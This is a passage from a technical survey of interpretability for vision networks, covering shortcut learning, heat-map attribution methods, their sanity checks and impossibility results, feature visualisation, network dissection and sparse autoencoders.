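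The networks trained on X-rays with the lungs covered scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on X-rays from another collection, so what they had learned was mostly specific to PadChest. Sourget and colleagues could recognise pacemakers as one cue in the complete X-rays. In the covered ones, a heat map highlighted areas at the edge of the image that had no apparent connection with disease. The researchers suggest that noise from particular scanners could also serve as a shortcut, which doctors could not easily find by eye or with a heat map.

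The same test was applied to a network trained to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose this eye disease from the optic disc. The network's AUC was close to chance when the disc was covered and 0.78 when only the disc was visible. Slightly enlarging the visible area only in the glaucoma pictures raised the AUC to 1.0. The network apparently used the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma, so knowing that it relied on the correct part of the picture would have given false confidence.

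Networks can also use signs of one disease to predict another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to a healthy person's X-ray, then measured how the predictions of existing networks changed. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other condition tested, even in the network least prone to such errors. The image generator often enlarged the heart by mistake, so some of the increases may have been correct.

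Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays removed most of the effect. It also raised the AUC on outside data for five of the six conditions, compared with training on the same real X-rays alone. However, the new network tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, probably because each edited X-ray had only one disease added.

### How much closer training can bring networks to people

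These faults may come from particular training methods, and better training may remove them. The table of shuffled and smoothed pictures supports this view. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when small tiles were shuffled, with no change to its design, and CLIP nearly matched people. On the new test by Kim and colleagues, two families of large vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, relied more on shape than on texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks shift towards shape when their training imitates how human sight develops, although it measures shape bias with the old conflict ratio.

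Each remedy seems to correct only part of the difference. Feather and colleagues found that training on repainted images, which increases the use of shape, made metamers no easier to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to label adversarial examples correctly, helped, but metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. The adversarially trained networks that best resisted attacks did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

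Networks have nevertheless caught up with people in accuracy on distorted pictures. Older tests used blur and noise, which are common in the huge web collections now used for training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that networks are unlikely to have encountered, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. It compared 19 people with many vision models, the newest being GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, whereas people had easily won such comparisons a few years earlier.

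The models still made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this by error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers each get 80% of pictures right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they agree on 81% instead, κ is about 0.4. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had in earlier work on older models, although the newer models were much more accurate.

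A low κ means little without knowing how well people agree with one another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used human agreement as the baseline and grouped distortions by how difficult people found them. The vision-language models, versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mildly distorted pictures. On badly distorted ones, convolutional networks agreed with people less than vision transformers did, and sometimes hardly at all. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

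These comparisons leave out the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent multimodal models make far fewer errors than their predecessors when describing pictures, including scenes of complex social behaviour. Only errors about spatial relations remained, and these damaged the descriptions least. But better descriptions don't require human-like perception. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested a large image encoder, the part of such a model that turns pictures into numbers. People could see a change in contrast from about level 6 on the scale used, while the encoder's output barely differed between levels 5 and 20. Ignoring contrast may well help with recognising objects.

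Low agreement makes a network's mistakes hard for people to predict, because they naturally expect it to struggle with the pictures they find hard themselves. That expectation is a poor guide when the network's errors agree with theirs only slightly more than chance, even if the network is more accurate than they are.

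## Heat maps of the pixels that mattered

When a network gives a surprising label, people usually want to know which part of the picture was responsible. A heat map shows how important each pixel or region was to one output, such as the score for "leopard". Software usually draws the map over the photograph, with the important areas in bright colours. Researchers also make heat maps for X-rays, video and printed text.

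"Importance" can mean several things, and different methods can give different maps for the same picture and the same network.

### Slopes and saturation

The simplest map comes straight from the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used backpropagation to find how fast the score S of a class changes as each pixel value x changes. A colour pixel has three values, and they kept the steepest of the three slopes:

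M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|

They reasoned that, very close to a given picture, the score behaves like a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the slopes as the weights.

These maps are often bright where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but that system was trained on more than class labels. A map can locate the object without showing what the network relied on, which might be the background.

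A slope also describes only tiny changes, and this causes trouble when the network already has all the evidence it needs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function f has one input, x. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant, even though the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. Similarly, if a leopard's spots had already raised the score as far as they could, the slope of the score with respect to those pixels might be 0.

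Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which measures the slopes all the way along a path. The path starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and turns it gradually into the picture x. Each pixel's score, or attribution, is the total change in its value multiplied by its average slope along the path:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. With many pixels, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A program can approximate the average slope from 20 to 300 points along the path.

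The choice of baseline strongly affects the attributions. With a black baseline, x(i) − x′(i) is 0 for every black pixel, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, even if the network recognises a black cat mainly by its fur.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from general principles because they didn't trust the available tests. If blotting out the pixels a map highlights lowers the network's score, the map may be right, or the network may be reacting to a picture unlike any in its training data. One of their principles is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples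 to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of principles that do single out the method, though satisfying them doesn't guarantee that a map will answer a user's question.

### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, scores regions instead of pixels. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still record roughly where things are in the picture. For each unit k, the program averages the slope of the class score over all positions in the unit's map A. It then adds up the maps, using these averages as weights, and removes negative totals:

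a(k) = average over i, j of ∂S / ∂A(k, i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ a(k) · A(k, i, j) )

Suppose the layer has two units, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. If their activations in the top left corner are 3 and 1, that corner's score is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. If their activations in the bottom right corner are 0 and 4, the score there is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The finished map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class.

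The map is coarse. In AlexNet and in VGG-16, another widely used convolutional network, it has 14×14 cells, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels of a 224×224 picture. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied it by a sharper map from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that sets negative slopes to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

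The Grad-CAM paper tested whether the maps were faithful to the network by masking patches of each picture and comparing the resulting changes in the score with the maps. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but its correlation was still weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the masking, which has its own problems.

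In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat almost imperceptibly, so that the network called it an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 40% to practically zero, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but it also means that the map did not show that the network had stopped recognising the dog.

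### Covering parts of the picture

A more direct approach, known as occlusion, is to hide part of the picture and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

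Occlusion can highlight a different part of an image than the activations do. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the top convolutional layer responded to writing on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the occluding square covered a wheel.

Hiding one region at a time gives misleading results when regions overlap in what they tell the network. Suppose a network gives these scores for "leopard", depending on which parts of the animal are visible:

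| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Spots only | 6 |
| Face only | 4 |
| Spots and face | 8 |

Hiding the spots lowers the score by 4 points and hiding the face lowers it by 2, which accounts for only 6 of the 8 points. If either part alone were enough for a score of 8, hiding just one would not change the score, and occlusion would show both as unimportant. Saturation therefore affects methods that hide whole regions as well as those that make small changes.

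LIME hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grey out random selections of them, and record the network's output f for each version. They then fit a simple formula to these outputs, in which z(i) is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

g(z) = w(0) + Σ w(i) · z(i)

The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π gives more weight to versions closer to the original. A limit on the number of regions keeps the result readable. If all four versions of the leopard count equally, the spots get a weight of 5, the face gets 3 and the constant is 0.5. The formula gives 8.5 for the full picture, but the true score is 8.

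Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of such a formula. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding a region won't reveal this, because the other regions are still sepia. The network may also depend on combinations of regions that no weighted sum can capture. The result also depends on how the program divides the picture into regions. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four ways of dividing biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly between them.

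SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaces LIME's rough choices with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Imagine revealing the regions one by one, in every possible order. Each region's share is the average amount by which it raises the score when it appears:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out region i. The leopard's spots add 6 if they come first and 4 if they come after the face, so their share is 5. The face adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the spots, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 8.

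Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this one has three properties. The shares add up to the output, a region that is absent gets nothing, and a region's share never falls if the network changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With 50 regions there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so programs have to sample. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's own fitting procedure yields Shapley values if a version with v visible regions gets this weight, where C(M, v) is the number of ways to choose v regions out of M:

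π = (M − 1) / ( C(M, v) · v · (M − v) )

The weight is infinite when all or none of the regions are visible, so the formula must match the network's output exactly in those two cases.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, although both account for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input that is 1, because raising the other does not change the output along the path from the baselines to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what experiment on the function could settle it.

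### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A heat map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. In one test they replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps shouldn't look like those of a network trained on the correct labels.

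| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still looks plausible |

Guided Grad-CAM's maps also stayed almost the same when the network's weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from the failing methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network, and found them strikingly similar. People tend to find a map convincing when it outlines the object neatly, but an edge detector can draw that outline from the photograph alone.

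The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison includes the maps' plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without the signs, the maps remained similar, and people could still make out the bird in the picture.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced this to the factor x(i) − x′(i) in the formula. With a black baseline, that factor is the photograph itself, so multiplying by it leaves a faint copy of the photograph in any map. When they left it out, the maps looked random once three layers of the network had random weights. However, without the factor, the attributions no longer add up to the change in output. Guided Backpropagation has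 no such factor and fails because it alters the slopes as they pass back through the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what the test with random weights shows. An ordinary ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle. Even a random network responds to edges, so its map may highlight the object, which may also be what the trained network's map should highlight. The two maps would then match only because the task was too easy to reveal a difference between them.

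They therefore built tasks in which they knew which part of the picture mattered. In one, each picture contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. For a network trained to about 77% accuracy, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas for a random network they highlighted both photographs. Guided Backpropagation thus passed the kind of test it had previously failed.

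*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a review by Chaszczewicz (2023), concludes from this dispute that no single check can be used to judge a method for every task. That seems right, but it doesn't make Guided Backpropagation suitable for everyday use. Most people apply heat maps to ordinary photographs with one main object, and on these the method produces nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Passing the checks is also weak evidence for a method, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong.

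### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Someone looking at a heat map often wants to know what would happen if a part of the picture were different. Attributions that add up to the output can fail to answer this even when the network is tiny. Take two networks with one input x, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the picture:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture. A's output rises all the way, while B's rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, with a slope of −1 at the picture. Completeness means that attributions must add up to the change in output, so the only input gets an attribution of 1 in both networks. From this number alone, a person can't tell whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise or lower the output.

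Conversely, an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the network ignores the pixel. Let C(x) be the larger of x and 1 − x. For every x above 0.5, C gives the same output as A. But C is 1 at both the baseline and the picture, so the pixel's attribution is 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. Imagine any rule that looks at a pixel's attribution and answers "rising" or "falling". Let its sensitivity be the chance that it answers correctly for whichever rising network it handles worst, and its specificity the same for falling networks. Then:

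specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So a rule that is right at least 90% of the time about every rising network is right at most 10% of the time about some falling one. A coin toss is right 50% of the time about each kind, for a total of 100%, and no rule can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to judging whether the network responds to the pixel at all.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives every input the attribution it would have if its function stood alone. The theorem also assumes that the pixel can vary in both directions from its present value, and that the baseline reaches outside the range of changes being considered, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. The set of possible networks must include functions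 made of straight pieces, like B. ReLU networks of reasonable size can easily produce such functions.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than B, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on three sets of simple images. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions showed how the output would respond. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of numbers, such as chemical measurements of wine, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. The image experiments are a harsh test because people don't read heat maps one pixel at a time, but the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

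For small enough changes to the pixels, the plain gradient correctly shows how the output changes, which integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee. All of these methods work if the network is just a weighted sum. Anyone can also test the network directly by changing the pixels and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the watermark moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this is practical only for a narrow question.

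### Features that carry the same information

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, which creates another difficulty. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are equal in every photograph. Network P uses only pixel 1, and network Q uses only pixel 2. The two networks give the same answers, and chance during training could decide which one an engineer gets.

Now try to rank the two pixels by importance. A faithful ranking puts pixel 1 first for P and pixel 2 first for Q. A stable ranking is the same for both networks, and a complete one allows no ties. No ranking can meet all three conditions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove this for any group of correlated features, with a proof that a computer has checked. "Complete" here means only that the ranking decides every pair, and has nothing to do with attributions adding up. (The paper describes the theorem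 of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since integrated gradients has both properties.)

The proof assumes only that, for any two features in the group, training can produce one network that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. This seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found that rankings were unstable in 68% of them. Their theorem is about the importance of features over a whole data set, but the argument about P and Q applies equally to the heat map of a single photograph.

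One way around the theorem is to give up stability and explain each network separately. A person who wants to know how P works loses nothing by this, because P and Q do work differently. The other way is to average the attributions of many networks and accept ties. According to Caraker and colleagues, fewer than 1% of rankings reverse with at least 25 networks. The average describes what networks of this kind tend to use, but it may not be true of the one a hospital has installed. The theorem rules out using one network's map to show which pixels matter for recognising cats in general.

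### Whether the maps help people

Early studies with people were encouraging. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object the map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time when the map was made with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time when it was made with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%.

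In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could apparently pick out the better network from its maps. But both kinds of map barely change when the weights are random, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its different design produces neater pictures.

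Neither study asked people to predict what a network would do. Later studies did, or came closer to doing so, and their results were less encouraging. *HIVE* (2022) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people more likely to trust a network's answer, even when it was wrong, and did not help them enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is worrying in medicine, because clinicians in a survey that Chaszczewicz cites saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions.

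In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,000 people studied a classifier's answers and then tried to predict its answers to new pictures. Some of them were also given heat maps to study. How much the maps helped varied widely with the task. They helped people understand a classifier that relied on the background instead of the animal, but didn't help them understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs.

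The difference probably depends on what the person has to learn from the map. If a network relies on the snow behind a dog, the highlighted location is enough to show that. But if it confuses two similar kinds of fox, the map highlights a fox in either case, so the location doesn't explain the confusion.

Heat maps are least reliable for shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to rely on planted cues. The explanation methods did poorly when users didn't know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not. The scanner noise that Sourget and colleagues suspected in chest X-rays would also be hard to see.

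### The best case for heat maps

Heat maps have been most useful when a network's shortcut was visible, was confined to one part of the image and could be tested afterwards. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but scored 82% in a later test. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles, and it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, the network scored 90% on a more balanced test.

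Anyone who thought to count men and women could have found the imbalance. The map suggested what to count, and the retraining then confirmed it. Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar success with text. A classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

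A map takes little work to make, and a wrong suggestion does limited harm if someone tests it before acting on it. Among the quick methods, Grad-CAM is a reasonable choice for generating such suggestions, since it passed the checks with random weights and shuffled labels and agreed with masking better than older methods did in its creators' own comparison. Occlusion is slower, but each score comes from an actual experiment on the network, even if the grey square makes the picture unnatural. When the question is already specific, such as whether a watermark affects the diagnosis, it is better to skip the map, edit the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes.

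## Describing what single units and directions respond to

Heat maps explain one picture at a time. To describe what a unit responds to in general, researchers usually look at pictures that activate it strongly, which they either generate or select from a large collection.

### Making a picture that activates a unit

Feature visualisation makes the pictures by gradient ascent. As in the search for metamers, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed. This time it moves every pixel x a little way up the slope of the unit's activation a:

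new pixel = old pixel + step size × ∂a/∂x

The hand-made filter for vertical edges has weights of 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. If we ignore the ReLU, each pixel's slope is the weight that covers it. The program brightens the left column until it reaches 255 and darkens the right column to 0, for an activation of 3 × 255 = 765. The middle column has a slope of 0, so its pixels keep their random starting values. The finished picture therefore shows an edge plus noise that has nothing to do with the unit.

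In deep layers, noise dominates the picture. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential online article, plain gradient ascent produces fine, meaningless-looking patterns that activate the unit very strongly, much as adversarial examples do. Researchers therefore restrict the picture. Some blur it slightly at every step, which also weakens real edges. Others shift, rotate or resize it at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. The most realistic results come from using a second network that has learned what photographs look like, but it's hard to know whether a detail came from the unit or from that network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly warns that hand-made restrictions may add biases of their own.

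The article argues for generating pictures by gradient ascent, rather than relying on photographs alone, because things in photographs tend to occur together, whereas gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation. A single generated picture can still suggest too narrow a description of a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, the picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the program had to make several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common feature was the texture of fur. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars, and no single description covered them.

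### Photographs and labelled concepts

Top-activating images are the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most. They are realistic and easy to obtain, but someone has to guess what they have in common. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that a texture and a colour often appear in exactly the same places, so two features with different meanings can have nearly identical top images. In early layers, a feature may respond to only one small patch of a photograph, so the whole photograph is little help. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches instead.

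Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the guessing with a measurement. They combined several collections of pictures in which labels mark the regions that contain a given colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. For each unit, their program finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceed across the whole collection. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the picture, keeps the region M above that level, and compares it with the region L that carries a concept's label:

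IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the unit and the label share, divided by the number covered by at least one of them, with both counted over all the pictures. If the unit marks 100 pixels, the label covers 120 and they share 20, the IoU is 20/200 = 0.1. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share 8% of their pixels. Changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that it leaves the ranking of networks much the same.

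One study tested automatic labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each unit, people saw 15 pictures with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and said whether the label described most of those regions. The test covered only units that people had been able to describe consistently. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the last convolutional layer, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels that people had written.

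Sensible labels for the same unit can differ. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the examples, but only "horizontal lines" suggests that the unit would also respond to a window blind.

The method can only find concepts that are in its collection. It also keeps only the best-matching label for each unit, which hides polysemantic units. A unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars would get one of those labels at most.

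Bau and colleagues also tested whether there is good reason to study single units. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so real networks line up some features with single units more than chance would produce. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than units did.

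### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they handle photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of synthetic picture that gradient ascent produces. Three more units combine them, with k a very large number:

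B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic picture, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but gradient ascent on A produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed the whole last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa.

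A second trick, which needs no classifier, works because synthetic pictures usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay at zero until the activation passes the level photographs reach. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide something from a regulator who relied on visualisations.

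For their next experiment, they used an ordinary GoogLeNet that nobody had tampered with. They made visualisations for its classes and compared the activations these caused with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means that a visualisation of a class resembles photographs of that class as closely as the photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A synthetic "cat" thus gets its high class score through largely different activations from those a photograph of a cat causes. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, but the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

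A visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest, but knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for several kinds of function, including neural networks. Even if someone knows the highest and lowest activations and the pictures that produce them, no method of predicting the unit's activation on other pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between those two values.

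Two edge filters can reach their highest and lowest values on the same images and still respond differently to others. Suppose one filter's left column has weights 1, 1, 1 and the other's has 0.1, 0.1, 2.8, from top to bottom, while both have −1, −1, −1 in the right column. Before the ReLU, both reach their highest value, 765, when the left column is white and the right column black, and their lowest, −765, when the colours are reversed. But for a black patch with white pixels in the bottom left corner and in two places on the right, the first filter gives −255, which is nearer its minimum, and the second gives 204, which is nearer its maximum.

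This is a worst case, and real units may behave more simply. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm an explanation. They also recommend looking at photographs alongside the visualisations.

### How well people can predict a unit

A good description of a unit should let someone predict its activation on a new picture. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks. Each participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Participants gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

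People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both, although they helped more in a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in the ordinary one.

The test photographs in this task were the ones with the highest and lowest activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained like CLIP, with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic visualisations it fell almost to 50%. Photographs at the 99th percentile still activate the unit strongly, since only 10,000 in a million would activate it more.

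Activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak, which suggests that units do not have separate modes for extreme and ordinary activations. Two modes would have explained why examples of extreme activations revealed little about ordinary ones. People had learned to recognise the pictures that produced the most extreme activations, but not much else about the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, trained on between one million and 400 million images, and found that neither more weights nor more training images made the networks easier to describe. The newer designs were slightly harder to describe than GoogLeNet. There had been reason to hope for an improvement, because networks with more units might need less superposition and networks trained on more data had started to make decisions more like people's.

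A later experiment found a flaw in the task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could answer correctly by using the weakly activating pictures to work out what the unit did not respond to. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

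The 80% is therefore partly a product of the task, which raises some networks' scores more than others. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above guessing and the transformer about 26, which reverses their order. The new gap is small, given that each baseline is uncertain by about two points, but it makes the original ranking unreliable.

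### The sparse autoencoder

Much of the difficulty may come from describing units when the network's features are directions spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that looks for those directions. It takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a list of feature strengths f, most of which should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this standard form:

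encode: f = ReLU( W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

decode: x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f(k)

The encoder computes each feature's strength by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant, and setting negative results to zero. The decoder has one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the activations. The loss is the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for every active feature. Gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights to lower the loss, without using labels. There are usually far more features than units. For example, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for a vision transformer that represents each patch with 768 numbers. Another common version, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

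The earlier example of three colours stored in two units shows both how this works and how it can go wrong. Here is an autoencoder with four features, in which every encoder constant is −1 and the decoder's constant is 0:

```
               decoder          encoder
red           1     0          2     0
green       -0.5   0.87       -1     1.73
blue        -0.5  -0.87       -1    -1.73
red+green    0.5   0.87        1     1.73
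```

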